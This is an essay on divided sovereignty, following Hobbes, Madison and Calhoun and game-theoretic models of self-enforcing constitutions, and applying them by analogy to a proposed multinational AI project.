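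The encyclopedia answers Hoadly that what a rule requires can differ from what its interpreter believes it requires, so an interpreter can be wrong and other people can see it. In New Zealand the courts may not strike down a statute for exceeding constitutional limits, so Parliament interprets its own limits, and it generally respects them. This is a good answer to the claim that Parliament has no limits. It is a weaker answer to the question of what would happen if Parliament stopped respecting them, because the remedy is political pressure, which works only while voters can still apply it.

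The Hobbes scholar S. A. Lloyd argues that a complex system such as the American one may escape the regress without a single interpreter if determinate rules govern it. Her argument appears in "Locating Sovereignty in Systems of Divided and Limited Government", a chapter of *Sovereignty and the New Executive Authority* (edited by Claire Finkelstein and Michael Skerker, 2018). Determinate rules, in this sense, leave no doubt about whose decision counts at each stage, though the same person doesn't decide every time. When the president vetoes a bill, for example, two-thirds of each house can pass it anyway, and if they don't, the veto stands.

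On this view, a constitution can turn a whole government into one decision-maker, just as a voting rule can turn an assembly into one. Lloyd adds that those who enforce decisions must obey whoever has the authority to make them. If a court has the last word on who won an election, the people who guard the government buildings must act on its ruling, even if their usual commander lost.

The strongest reply is that rules cannot cover every emergency, so somebody has to decide whether there is one and which rules to set aside. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency of this kind. Schmitt read Hobbes as an ally. In a passage that the European Hobbes Society quotes, he credited Hobbes with seeing that the sovereignty of law is only "the sovereignty of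 men who draw up and administer this law".

The American presidential election of 1876 tests both views. Three southern states sent Congress rival sets of results, and the presidency depended on them. The Constitution provided for counting the votes but did not make clear who should choose between rival results. Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate. Congress set up a fifteen-member commission, which decided every disputed case by eight votes to seven for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes. Many Democrats were furious, but informal bargains over the South helped persuade enough of them to accept the result for Hayes to take office.

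Schmitt was right that such gaps occur and that particular people have to fill them. But the commission had power over only this one dispute and dissolved when it was over. Calling it sovereign would extend the word to anyone who settles a hard case. For Schmitt's argument to hold, there must be a person or body that fills every gap and that nobody can refuse, and in 1877 there wasn't one. England had none in 1642 either, and the result was war. Lloyd's rules can reduce the number of gaps, but the parties must also prefer a bargain to a fight when a gap appears.

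### A circle instead of a chain

Hobbes argued that a second sovereign would need a third to punish it, without asking whether the first could do so. If only a stronger party can punish another, two parties can't punish each other, since they can't each be stronger than the other. A third party changes this, because any two can combine against the other.

Suppose three towns share a dam. Town A can raise 100 armed men, town B 80 and town C 70. If A seizes the dam, B and C can send 150 men to take it back. If B seizes it, A and C can send 170, and if C does, A and B can send 180. Each town faces punishment from the other two and can help punish either of them. Hobbes pictured a chain of enforcers with somebody at the top, but these towns have no superior. They don't need a fourth town to watch the punishers, because they already watch one another.

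The circle has two requirements. The first is that no member is stronger than all the others combined. Town A has 100 of the three towns' 250 men, so it can hold the other two down if it recruits another 51 and they recruit nobody. Hobbes saw this danger in small groups, where "small additions on the one side or the other" are enough to decide a war and so encourage somebody to start one.

B and C must also be able to act together. They must find out about the seizure, agree that it is one and march before A has fortified the dam. Hobbes doubted that people without a common commander could do this, because they would hinder one another and "a very few that agree together" could subdue them. A permanent joint command would make B and C a single party with 150 men, and A would then have a superior. B and C therefore have to be able to combine when somebody breaks the agreement and separate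 again afterwards.

They also need a reason to do so. A might offer C a share of B's water for staying at home. If C accepts and A conquers B, C is left without an ally, with 70 men against at least 100. C would refuse if it looked far enough ahead, but it may not. Game theorists have modelled when the threat to combine is credible. Zenzinger criticises Hampton's theory for relying on similar foresight in people who often lack it under the theory's own assumptions.

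Rome had an informal circle of this kind in the 50s BC, when Pompey, Caesar and Crassus dominated its politics. Crassus died on campaign against the Parthians in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. Other events had also divided them, including the death of Pompey's wife, Caesar's daughter. But with Crassus gone, neither man had to fear that his rival would gain a powerful third partner.

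A decisive asset violates the first requirement by definition, so the nine governments in Forethought's plan could restrain one another only until one of them could run a decisive system alone.

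## Madison's case for divided sovereignty

Madison also wanted parties that could restrain one another without a superior. His parties were offices under one constitution, and most of them, unlike the towns around the dam, commanded no armed men. Many of the first American state constitutions declared that the legislative, executive and judicial departments must stay separate but provided no means of enforcing this. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison called such declarations "parchment barriers" and described how they had failed in two states.

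Virginia's constitution forbade mixing the legislative, executive and judicial departments. But the governor and the judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them also needed its approval to stay in office. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, who wrote that the legislators had decided cases that belonged to the courts and were getting used to directing the governor whenever they were in session. Jefferson thought the other two departments could not resist effectively, because the legislators could put any decision into the form of a law that bound them.

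Pennsylvania had a council of censors to report whether the government was obeying the constitution. The council that met in 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, violated the right to trial by jury, and altered judges' salaries that the constitution fixed. Both sides on the council accepted most of these facts. But a new council met only every seven years, so its findings could come long after the violations.

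The rules in both states were clear, and the breaches were easy to see, but nobody had both the power and a reason to stop the legislature at the time. Hobbes would have concluded that one body should hold all the powers, whereas Madison wanted each department to have the means to defend its own.

### Offices that can defend themselves

Madison's argument in *The Federalist 51* has roughly these steps:

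1. People in office tend to extend their power, and written boundaries alone don't stop them.
2. To resist one another, offices need wills of their own, so the holders of one should have as little say as possible in choosing or paying the holders of another.
3. Each office needs a legal power that can stop the others, such as a veto or control of money.
4. Its holders will use that power only if giving way would cost them something personally.
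5. When offices meet these conditions, an attempt by one to take over another's work runs into resistance.
6. So the offices can keep one another within their limits without a superior.

Taken strictly, Step 2 would require the people to choose the president, the legislators and the judges by separate routes. Madison made an exception for judges because they need special qualifications, and because he thought their permanent posts would soon stop them feeling indebted to whoever appointed them.

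Step 3 was harder, because the departments weren't equally strong. A legislature makes the laws and controls the money, so Madison expected it to dominate any republic. He wanted to split it into two houses chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the president. He doubted that an absolute veto would work, since a president might be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in a crisis. Under the Constitution's two-thirds rule, a president who keeps the support of just over a third of either house can sustain a veto even if everyone else in Congress opposes it, so the weaker department can defend itself with allies inside the stronger one.

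Madison considered all this secondary to dependence on the people, which he called "the primary controul on the government". But a majority of the people can also threaten the rights of the rest. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 24 October 1787, Madison imagined three people, two of whom share an interest against the third. Nobody would trust the two to protect the third person's rights, and he saw no reason to put more trust in a majority of three thousand.

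Madison's remedy was a large country, with so many trades, regions and sects that a majority would seldom have a common reason to oppress anybody. The circle of towns has the weakness he described, because B and C could combine to rob A as easily as to punish it, and three members are too few for shifting alliances to protect anyone. Forethought's nine governments are also few, and the United States and any five partners could outvote the other three on every major decision.

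### Whether one branch is still supreme

Guyer (2021), in *Is Sovereignty Divided Still Sovereignty?*, emphasizes Madison's admission that the legislature predominates. He argues that the Constitution gives Congress the final say on many of the most important matters. Congress alone can raise taxes, fund an army and declare war. It can also override a veto or remove a president, and the president has no appeal. Guyer thinks Madison must have assumed that three truly equal branches would end in stalemate, so one had to be superior. If so, the American system has something close to an undivided sovereign.

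Guyer compares this with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's 1797 theory, which also gave the powers of government to three separate holders. Kant made the legislature sovereign, as the voice of the people, and called the ruler its agent. The legislature could depose a ruler who broke the law but could not punish him. Punishment is the executive's job, and nobody can lawfully coerce the person who holds all the means of coercion. Guyer concludes that Kant's executive is supreme in fact, and Hobbes's militia argument leads to the same conclusion.

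Kant compared people to trees in a forest, which grow straight because they crowd one another, and a ruler to a tree alone in a field, whose branches grow in any direction. He could only hope for rulers with good will. Guyer is right that Madison needed good will too, since no constitution can guarantee it, but Madison needed less of it because his officeholders always constrain one another.

Guyer's claim about Congress is weaker than it looks. Congress can overrule a president when two-thirds of both houses agree, but Madison divided Congress to make such agreement rare. Congress also can't amend the Constitution without three-quarters of the states, and it relies on the executive to carry out its laws. Hobbes wanted a sovereign who is always available to settle disputes, and a body that is only rarely supreme can't be that sovereign.

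His more serious worry is that, in practice, a determined president can take the final say if the legislature is passive. Congress last declared war in 1942, and presidents have since sent troops to fight in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere without a declaration. Madison had built his strongest defences against the legislature, the branch that had overstepped its powers in Virginia and Pennsylvania.

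### Rivalry between parties

The best-known modern objection is to step 4. In "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (*Harvard Law Review*, June 2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officeholders identify with their party rather than their branch. Pildes repeated the case in a lecture the next year, saying that the central dynamic of government is competition between parties, not between the legislature, the executive and the courts, according to NYU Law's summary, *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*.

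A senator from the president's party usually gains when the president succeeds and loses votes when the president fails. If the senator lets the president take over some of the Senate's work, the Senate's loss is spread over a hundred members and many years. Madison's check therefore weakens when one party holds Congress and the presidency, and may turn into constant obstruction when different parties hold them. Congress has the same legal means of resistance in both cases, but its members have different motives for using them.

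The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) accepts much of this description but denies that Madison meant party rivalry. It argues that the separation of powers has broken down if members of Congress defend Congress's powers only against presidents of the other party. That is a fair statement of Madison's standard, but his prediction still failed. He had promised a system that would work with ordinarily ambitious people, and such people turned out to tie their ambitions to parties.

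Elinson (2023) offers a better reply in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, arguing that critics of Madison overlook conflict within each party. In 1937, Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate when President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, asked for power to add up to six justices to the Supreme Court. The Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. In 1974, leading Republicans told Richard Nixon, a fellow Republican, that he would lose a Senate trial, and he resigned.

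These cases show that the motive can survive when officeholders share a party. But the Democrats of 1937 included southern conservatives and northern liberals who disagreed about much, and American parties have since become much more uniform. The objection therefore limits Madison's claim without refuting it. Offices check one another when the people in them are rivals, and a constitution can encourage rivalry but can't ensure it. A board of governments has an advantage here, because its members answer to different publics and a single party couldn't easily run them all.

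### Two governments over the same citizen

Madison counted the states as a further safeguard. The people first divide power between the federal government and the states, and each then divides its share among departments. He called this arrangement a "double security". Each level of government would control the other while also controlling itself.

In *The Federalist 39* (1788), Madison explained how one country could have two governments, neither subordinate to the other. He found that the Constitution had features of both a national government and a league of states. Each state had to ratify for itself, as in a league, because no majority of Americans could bind a state that refused. But federal laws would apply to individual citizens, as in a nation. The House of Representatives would represent people and the Senate would represent states. An amendment would need more than the majority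 that would be enough in a purely national government, but less than the unanimity a league would require.

The extent of federal power mattered most for sovereignty. A national legislature can abolish a town council at will. Under the Constitution, Congress would have power only over listed subjects, and the states would keep "a residuary and inviolable sovereignty" over everything else. Neither government would be subject to the other within its own sphere.

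A follower of Hobbes would ask what stops the federal government from marching in anyway. Madison gave his answer two weeks later.

### Half a million men with muskets

In *The Federalist 46* (1788), Madison considered the worst case, in which the federal government had built the largest army the country could support and the army was completely devoted to it. He estimated that a country can permanently keep at most one per cent of its population as soldiers, or one in 25 of those able to bear arms. For the United States this meant at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. The states could raise nearly half a million militiamen against them, or about 17 to 20 for each soldier. His ratio implies that 625,000 to 750,000 Americans were able to bear arms, so his militia figure was not exaggerated.

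Madison's calculation depends on armed force coming from the many. Each unit of force was a man with a musket, and a ruler could not pay enough men to outnumber the rest. But Madison did not think numbers alone would be enough. The state governments would appoint the militia's officers and could coordinate resistance. An attack on one state would alarm the others, which would write to one another and plan together, as the colonies had done against Britain. The states' role is thus a reply to Hobbes, who doubted that people without a common commander could fight together.

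Hamilton had less faith in militias. Five weeks earlier, in *The Federalist 25*, he had argued that only a regular army can wage a sustained war against another regular army. But Madison's militiamen would outnumber the soldiers by 17 or 20 to one, so his conclusion holds unless one trained soldier is worth about that many militiamen. Training alone probably didn't make such a difference in 1788, when both sides would have carried similar muskets.

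Weapons can undermine Madison's calculation even when the army is small. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty in a population of some 340 million, or about 260 people for each soldier, compared with 100 in Madison's worst case. But hardly anyone would repeat his calculation today, because the citizens have rifles and the army has tanks and aircraft. The army is still limited by its need for crews, who have families and opinions. A weapon that needed almost nobody to run it would remove that limit too.

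Madison also assumed that the public would side with the states. He thought a federal government that depended on the people would not try to seize power, and that one that had lost their confidence would fail if it tried. He did not consider what would happen if the public were divided.

### Where Madison agreed with Hobbes

Madison agreed with Hobbes that divided authority was hopeless in one case, when a government's subjects were themselves governments. In *The Federalist 20* (1787), he and Hamilton called this arrangement, "a sovereignty over sovereigns," a solecism, or contradiction in terms.

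Madison and Hamilton's example was the Dutch Republic, a union of seven provinces. Important decisions needed the consent of every province and of the cities within each. The provinces were supposed to pay fixed shares of common expenses, but some did not. The willing ones paid at once and then tried to recover the money from the others, more than once "at the point of bayonet". They could collect by force because Holland was stronger than all the other provinces combined and some of the others were too small to resist. Madison and Hamilton thought this would be utterly impracticable in a union with several members of equal strength, each able to defend itself alone.

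The same problem had led the American convention to give up on a league. In his letter to Jefferson, Madison explained that nobody could expect all the states to obey federal law voluntarily. Forcing a state to obey would hurt innocent and guilty citizens alike and would look more like a civil war than like government. An officer can seize the cargo of a Boston merchant who refuses to pay a customs duty without disturbing his neighbours' trade, but if the government of Massachusetts refuses to pay, the other states must either send in troops or accept the refusal.

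Madison comes closer to Hobbes in the letter than in his published essays. He had wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws, and he was disappointed that the convention had rejected it by a bare majority. He argued that groups with different interests will interpret any line between two sets of powers differently. He wrote, much as Hobbes had of churches and kings, that even the obvious distinction between spiritual and temporal matters had led to conflict wherever people relied on it, until one side became supreme.

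Madison did not expect judges to solve this problem either. He thought a state willing to break federal law would not be very ready to obey a court, and that force would then be needed. Less than three months later, in *The Federalist 39*, he told the public that a federal tribunal would impartially decide disputes over the boundary between federal and state authority, and that this did not change the principle of divided power. He was campaigning for ratification by then, so the private letter is probably the better guide to his doubts.

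But Madison thought a society might not need complete supremacy anywhere, only a "controuling power" that could stop one level of government from encroaching on another. A body with a veto can block the states but not govern them, much like the holder of a kill switch in Forethought's plan.

His reasoning applies to any body whose members are states. Such a body can make rules for its members, but if a strong member breaks one, the others must choose between something close to war and doing nothing. If one member outweighs the rest, it can enforce the rules on everyone except itself. The United States, with half the data centres and 52 per cent of the votes, would have the position in Forethought's project that Holland had among the Dutch provinces. Madison's solution was to let the common government deal directly with individuals. An AI project would then need its own inspectors, courts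 and payroll, and the right to prosecute an engineer who copied the model weights on a government's orders, though it would still depend on the engineer's government to hand him over.

The Dutch Republic is weaker evidence against leagues than Madison and Hamilton suggested, since it won its independence from Spain and lasted about two centuries. They attributed its survival to the influence of its chief officer, the Stadtholder, to Holland's wealth and to pressure from dangerous neighbours. If they were right, a league can last while some other force holds its members together, but it is in danger when that force disappears.

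### Calhoun's objection

The lack of a judge between the states and the federal government became a problem for Madison again in the 1820s. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina, then vice-president, secretly drafted a protest against a federal tariff that hurt his state's cotton exporters. He wrote that to divide power and give one party the exclusive right to judge each party's share is "in reality not to divide at all". His *Fort Hill Address* (1831) added that it made no difference which department of the federal government did the judging, so the Supreme Court could not solve the problem.

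Calhoun agreed with Hobbes that sovereignty cannot be divided, but drew a conclusion Hobbes would have hated. In his speech *On Nullification and the Force Bill* (1833), he held that half a sovereignty makes no more sense than half a triangle. He argued that a sovereign can lend powers to agents but cannot give away part of its sovereignty. The states had been sovereign before the Constitution, so in his view each was still completely sovereign, and the federal government was their agent, much like Hobbes's vizier. A state could therefore declare a federal law void within its borders, which supporters called nullification. As Liberty Fund's discussion of Calhoun explains, he developed this theory to defend Southern institutions, above all slavery.

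The comparison with a triangle was a poor one, because a straight cut from one corner makes two triangles. Madison gave similar examples of division in his essay *Sovereignty* (1835). A majority in Virginia had let Kentucky become a separate state, and Massachusetts had done the same for Maine, so in each case one sovereignty had become two. Two states could also merge into one. He asked why, if two states could surrender all their sovereignty to each other, they could not surrender part of it, and why twenty states could not do the same.

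Madison thought the main question was whether the right people had divided sovereignty. He held that they had, because a majority of the people in each state, acting in their highest capacity, had approved the Constitution. He argued that people who could have given up all their sovereignty to form a single consolidated state could also give up part of it. He added that a state becomes a vassal if it submits to a foreign power in which it has no say, but states that make equal surrenders to one another each gain as much as they lose. He also remarked that it was hard to discuss the American system intelligibly "without admitting the divisibility of sovereignty", and he quoted an opponent who had referred in a speech to the sovereign power of both the Union and the states.

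Madison's examples don't show that two governments can share authority over the same people. After Kentucky left, Virginia ruled Virginians and Kentucky ruled Kentuckians, whereas the Constitution put two governments over each person. His point about partial surrender is stronger, but it shows only that the people had the right to divide sovereignty, not that the division would last. Bartelson's *On the Indivisibility of Sovereignty* notes that scholars have long objected to the doctrine of indivisibility because real states have almost always divided their authority. Calhoun could have accepted that observation by treating the divided powers as merely delegated.

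Madison still had to say who would settle disputes over how sovereignty was divided. He admitted in the essay that federal law is supreme in practice, and that this supremacy must include the power to interpret the law. In his letter to Trist, he had argued that if each of the 24 states could decide for itself, there would soon be different constitutions in different states. The states had to decide collectively. They had set up the Supreme Court for this purpose. If it failed, they could elect different people or amend the Constitution, and if that failed too, only force remained.

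This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the federal government judges its own case, since the people it rules can replace it and the states can change its powers. It also suggests that, short of war, any three-quarters of the states that agree on an amendment have the final say. Orestes Brownson reached a related conclusion after the Civil War in *The American Republic* (1866), where he placed sovereignty in the states united, not in each state individually. Such a sovereign is inactive most of the time, so it has the weakness Field found in Hobbes's sleeping sovereign.

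Calhoun's own theory implied the same sovereign. He accepted that three-quarters of the states could overrule a nullifying state by amending the Constitution. The overruled state was then sovereign only if it could leave the Union instead of submitting. His followers chose to leave, and the Newberry Library's *John C. Calhoun and American Disunion* credits the two treatises published after his death in 1850 with laying the philosophical groundwork for secession.

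### Secession and the war of 1861-65

South Carolina had tried nullification first. In November 1832 it passed an ordinance that declared the tariff void and threatened secession if Washington used force. It also claimed support from resolutions that Madison had written for Virginia in 1798 against federal laws on aliens and sedition. According to the essay *Calhoun versus Madison*, Madison protested vehemently. No other state joined in. Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to use force but also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina withdrew its ordinance. The general alarm described in *The Federalist 46* did not occur, because the other states did not see a tariff as tyranny.

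They were more evenly split over slavery. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the western territories, eleven states seceded, and at least 620,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The Union army's victory in 1865 settled whether states could secede, and the Supreme Court ruled four years later that no state could leave by its own decision.

A follower of Hobbes can say that the Civil War bears out the argument about the missing judge. Two authorities claimed the same citizens, no judge could decide between them, and they fought. Britain's Parliament, whose sovereignty was undivided, voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of its colonies without a war. But most British slaveholders lived overseas, in colonies that had no seats in Parliament and no means of resisting the navy. American slaveholders could raise armies, and it's not obvious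 that they would have given up slavery more peacefully if Congress had held undivided power.

Calhoun's followers could say that the outcome proved him right about the judge, since the federal government had decided the extent of its own powers and enforced the decision with troops. But the outcome weakened his claim that the states were still sovereign.

Madison's defenders can point out that sovereignty remained divided after the Union defeated secession. The victors put the South under military rule for a time and banned slavery, but they restored the states instead of abolishing them, and states still run their own courts and police. Lincoln faced an election during the war and at one stage expected to lose it. The strongest evidence for Madison is how the Union won. The federal government had only about 16,000 soldiers when the crisis began, fewer than Madison had supposed in his worst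 case. It could defeat eleven states because the others had some 22 million people, against about five and a half million free people in the Confederacy, and enough people in the Union states were willing to fight. By 1865 it had about a million men under arms, more than four times the one per cent of the population that Madison had thought possible, and most of them had enlisted in regiments that their states had raised.

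## When divided power enforces itself

Madison expected the states to help one another resist an overbearing federal government, but no other state joined South Carolina in 1832. An arrangement without a higher enforcer holds only if the other parties act when one breaks it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out when they will act.

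### A ruler and two groups of citizens

One of the best-known models of the problem is in the political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), which treats the defence of rights as a matter of coordination among citizens. In the model, a sovereign controls the government and faces two groups of citizens. He can respect the rights of both groups or violate those of one or both. The groups then decide simultaneously whether to resist. He loses power if both resist, but if only one does, he stays in power and the violation succeeds.

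The argument is easier to follow with numbers, and the ones here are only an illustration. Each group earns 10 a year, and the sovereign can confiscate 5 of it. Resisting costs a group 2, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, the confiscation fails. Suppose he robs group A and leaves group B alone:

| | B stays passive | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays passive** | A keeps 5, B keeps 10 | A keeps 5, B keeps 8 |
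| **A resists** | A keeps 3, B keeps 10 | A keeps 8, B keeps 8 |

Whatever A does, B keeps 10 if it stays passive and 8 if it resists. A therefore expects no help from B, and since resisting alone would leave A with 3 instead of 5, it submits. The sovereign wins even though the two groups could overthrow him together. If he robbed both groups, each would do better to resist as long as the other did too, so a careful sovereign robs only one.

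B's only reason to help A is to avoid future losses. If B abandons A this year, A will abandon B next year, and the sovereign can then rob both of them every year. B would save 2 this year but lose 5 every year after that, which leaves B worse off unless B counts a loss next year as less than about 29 per cent of the same loss today. B no longer has this reason to help if the sovereign convinces B that he will only ever rob A, perhaps because A has a different religion. Weingast notes that citizens find such asymmetries hard to overcome without some central guidance.

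The groups also have to agree about what counts as robbery. If the sovereign raises a tax on A, A may call it confiscation while B calls it A's fair share. Even if B privately agrees with A, neither can be sure that the other will act. A public rule, such as "no new tax without Parliament's consent", shows everyone when the sovereign has crossed the line and lets each group know that the other has seen it too. *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law* (Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, 2018) describes constitutional limits in Weingast's theory as "red lines" that coordinate opposition. So a written limit can be useful even though the text alone stops nobody. It still needs people with a motive to defend it, which the constitutions of Virginia and Pennsylvania lacked.

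Magna Carta failed for a similar reason. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists clear public limits among the conditions for a constitution to enforce itself, and the charter that King John accepted in June 1215 had many. It also let a committee of 25 barons seize his castles if he broke his promises. But nearly all of the 25 had rebelled against him, so his supporters had little reason to trust the committee's judgement. The Pope annulled the charter in August, and by the autumn England was at war.

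The Glorious Revolution of 1688, to which Weingast applied his model, fits it better. The Tories, the party of Church and Crown, had helped Charles II crush their rivals, the Whigs. When his brother James II began to attack the Tories' own privileges, leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Bill of Rights of 1689 then listed things no king could do, including keeping a peacetime army without Parliament's consent. Weingast (2005) observes in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises like this one. A crisis may help because it frightens both groups at once.

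Somebody has to announce that a ruler has crossed a red line. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) gives a reason to doubt the Hobbesian view that this person is the real sovereign. In its model, ordinary people punish violations by withdrawing cooperation or damaging the violator's reputation. An institution only has to tell them which acts deserve punishment, and they will follow it only if its rules are stable, open, general and clear. The institution has no force of its own, and it loses its influence if its rulings stop making sense to people. The judges approved Charles I's ship money levy in 1638, but within two years most of it was going unpaid.

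### A leader who needs his captains

Weingast's sovereign is already in power when the game begins, but the economist Roger Myerson started with a leader who still has to win power. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, imagined an island whose ruler collects its revenue until a challenger defeats him. To win a battle, a leader needs captains who will bring their men, and they come only if they expect a reward afterwards. Once he has won, he no longer needs them until the next challenge, so he is tempted to keep the money. If the captains foresee this, nobody will fight for him.

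In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives about once every five years, and fighting a battle costs each captain 5. Each contender has 30 captains and so an even chance of winning. Each captain must receive 2.5 a year for the risk to be worthwhile, or 75 in all, which leaves the ruler 15. If the ruler keeps paying, his position is worth 100 to him, allowing for the chance of defeat and the lower value of money in the future. If he cheats his captains and spends all the revenue until the next challenger overthrows him, it is worth 360. So his promise to pay is not credible when the worst consequence of breaking it is a lack of support in the next battle.

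Myerson's solution is a court where the captains regularly meet. If one of them complains of unpaid wages or fails to turn up, the others learn that the leader cheats. When the court is strong enough to bring him down at once, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays. An absolute leader's captains cannot see how he treats the others, so if he cheats one of them, he loses only that captain's support. In Myerson's example, an absolute leader cannot recruit anybody once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, while a leader with a strong court can recruit against rivals with up to 38.

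Myerson opens with lines from Shakespeare's *Richard II*, in which the Duke of York warns the King not to seize the inheritance of his exiled cousin, Henry Bolingbroke. The real Richard seized it in 1399. Every lord with land to pass on had reason to fear a king who took another lord's inheritance, and the great lords deserted Richard when Bolingbroke came back that summer to claim his estates. By the end of September, Bolingbroke was king.

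Hobbes thought limits weaken a ruler, but in Myerson's model a ruler without limits is too weak to win power. Hobbes could reply that a court able to depose the leader must be the sovereign. Myerson asks what stops the captains in the court from taking more than the leader promised them. He answers that they act together only when they all expect one another to, and that these expectations depend on the court's customs. If those customs demand equal shares, the captains become an oligarchy with no leader above them. But each new member then receives a full share, which reduces the others' shares, so the group stays small. In Myerson's example, oligarchies settle at 18 captains and monarchies at 30.

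The court protects only its own members, because the bargain is between the leader and his captains, and the islanders who pay the revenue have no part in it. The court also depends on the leader needing captains. A leader who could win his battles without them would not have to promise anyone anything.

### The people who carry out the orders

A ruler needs tax collectors, soldiers and judges even in peacetime. González de Lara, Greif and Jha (2008), in *Self-enforcing Constitutions and Economic Prosperity*, argue that such "administrators" have limited rulers more effectively than ordinary citizens have. The term covers anyone who carries out policy, including feudal lords, city governments and militias. Citizens who rebel face the full power of the state, which administrators can reduce by refusing to carry out orders.

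Their main example is Venice, which elected its ruler, the doge, for life. The early doges had full legal authority once in office, yet every attempt to set up a dictatorship failed. González de Lara and colleagues point out that would-be dictators concentrated on neutralising the great clans, which had their own men and resources, and that the clans usually did more than the general public to defeat them. In 1172, after a mob killed a doge who had mishandled a crisis with Byzantium, the leading families gained control of the election of his successors.

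They then guarded against one another. Members of the Great Council held offices for short terms and could not serve two in a row. Committees chosen by lot nominated important officers, and no family could have more than one member on a committee. Several boards had overlapping duties, so each could watch some of the others, and state attorneys examined every official at the end of his term. After a doge last tried to make himself dictator, in 1355, executioners with swords walked behind the doge in processions.

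Venice is good evidence that rivals can restrain one another for centuries without a higher enforcer. But by the end of the thirteenth century, membership of the Great Council had become hereditary, and its families were using their control of overseas trade to enrich themselves. Poland-Lithuania's nobles limited their king and used their power to tie the peasants to the land. A division of power protects those who take part in it, and other people benefit only if their interests happen to coincide with the participants' interests.

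González de Lara and colleagues also use the administrators to challenge Weingast's account of England. Land prices and interest rates show little risk of confiscation before, during or after the seventeenth-century conflicts, which suggests that property owners did not need the victory of 1688 to feel safe. English growth had already begun in the sixteenth century, and some of the country's worst abuses of property came after 1688, when Parliament was stronger. González de Lara and colleagues argue that the Crown could not easily rob lords and towns because it had long depended on them to carry out its policies. This is a strong objection to the view that the revolution made property secure, but a weaker one to the view that a public line helps people to resist, because administrators need to coordinate too.

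In *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, Dragu and Polborn (2021) model such an official as considering whether he will be punished for an illegal act after the ruler loses power, and what his colleagues will do with the same order. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official who obeys an illegal order gains 10 if the ruler survives and loses 30 if the ruler falls, while one who refuses loses 20 if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. The official should then obey if the ruler is more likely than not to survive. But the ruler's survival depends on how many officials obey, so the same officials might all obey or all refuse, depending on what they expect of one another.

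The law can shift those expectations. Naqvi and colleagues show that if a lawful government may not punish people for refusing unlawful orders, officials who expect legality to return have less to fear from refusing. Enough refusals may then persuade the government to return to the law, as the officials expected. The model assumes that everyone can recognise an unlawful order, so it applies less well to rulers who bend rules gradually. Apolte (2022), in *A theory of autocratic transition by government leaders*, examines the same problem from the ruler's side and finds that public support for a populist leader, corruption and a weak separation of powers all help leaders draw officials into breaking the constitution. The finding on separation of powers supports Madison's case for dividing power, but the one on public support would have worried him.

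On 23 February 1981 a Spanish officer named Antonio Tejero stormed parliament with some 200 armed police, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. González de Lara and colleagues say the coup failed because Spain's conscript soldiers refused to support their rebellious officer. But Tejero's men and the tank crews did obey, so this explains only part of the failure. The regional commanders mattered more, because nearly all of them stayed out. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then condemned the coup on television, in uniform, so each commander knew what the others had heard. The coup collapsed the next day.

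### How big a share keeps the peace

All three mechanisms affect the same calculation. Suppose a party to a shared arrangement gets benefits worth s. If it tries to seize sole control, it succeeds with probability p and gains V, or fails and loses L. On average the attempt is worth pV − (1 − p)L, so a party that cares only about its expected gain keeps to the arrangement if

s ≥ pV − (1 − p)L.

Suppose sole control is worth 100 to a party, a failed attempt to seize it is worth −50, and the party's share under the agreement is worth 20. If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, it is worth 40 − 30 = 10 on average, so the party does better by sharing. It has reason to keep the agreement until p passes about 0.47. At p = 0.9 an attempt is worth 90 − 5 = 85, so the party would need a share worth at least 85 to keep the agreement.

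Threatening harsher punishment helps less as p rises, because the punishment follows only if the attempt fails. To deter a party with a share of 20 and a 0.9 chance of success, the loss from failure would have to be 700, or seven times the value of sole control. At p = 0.99, it would have to be 7,900. In these terms, a resource is decisive when an attempt to seize sole control of it succeeds with a probability near 1. A party able to do that would stay in the arrangement only if it received nearly the whole prize, so power would be shared in name only.

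Hobbes and Madison can therefore both be right, at different values of p. Madison in effect argued that p was low, because militiamen would outnumber federal soldiers by at least 17 to one. Weingast's second group and the administrators also lower p, because a seizure fails if they refuse to cooperate. Myerson's court lowers V instead, since the leader cannot enjoy what he has withheld from his captains if they throw him out the same day. A continuing need for partners also lowers V. If the others would take their money and skills with them, leaving sole control worth only 25, a party with a share of 20 would keep the agreement even at p = 0.9, because an attempt to seize control would be worth 17.5.

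Strength alone does not explain why partners fight. Suppose two parties could each try to seize the whole, which is worth 100, and would lose 50 if they failed. Their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1. The stronger party wants at least 85, since that is what it would gain on average from an attempt. The weaker would accept anything, since it would lose 35 on average. They can therefore agree on a split of 85 and 15. As long as these values stay the same and the two chances add up to 1, the parties' minimum shares add up to 50, so there is always room for a bargain. The bargain fails if one of them expects the odds to change.

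### Promises that stop being credible

The political scientist James Fearon set out this difficulty in 1995, in an article on why rational states fight wars that leave both sides poorer. Theorists call it the commitment problem, because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself now to be generous later. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different causes of war.

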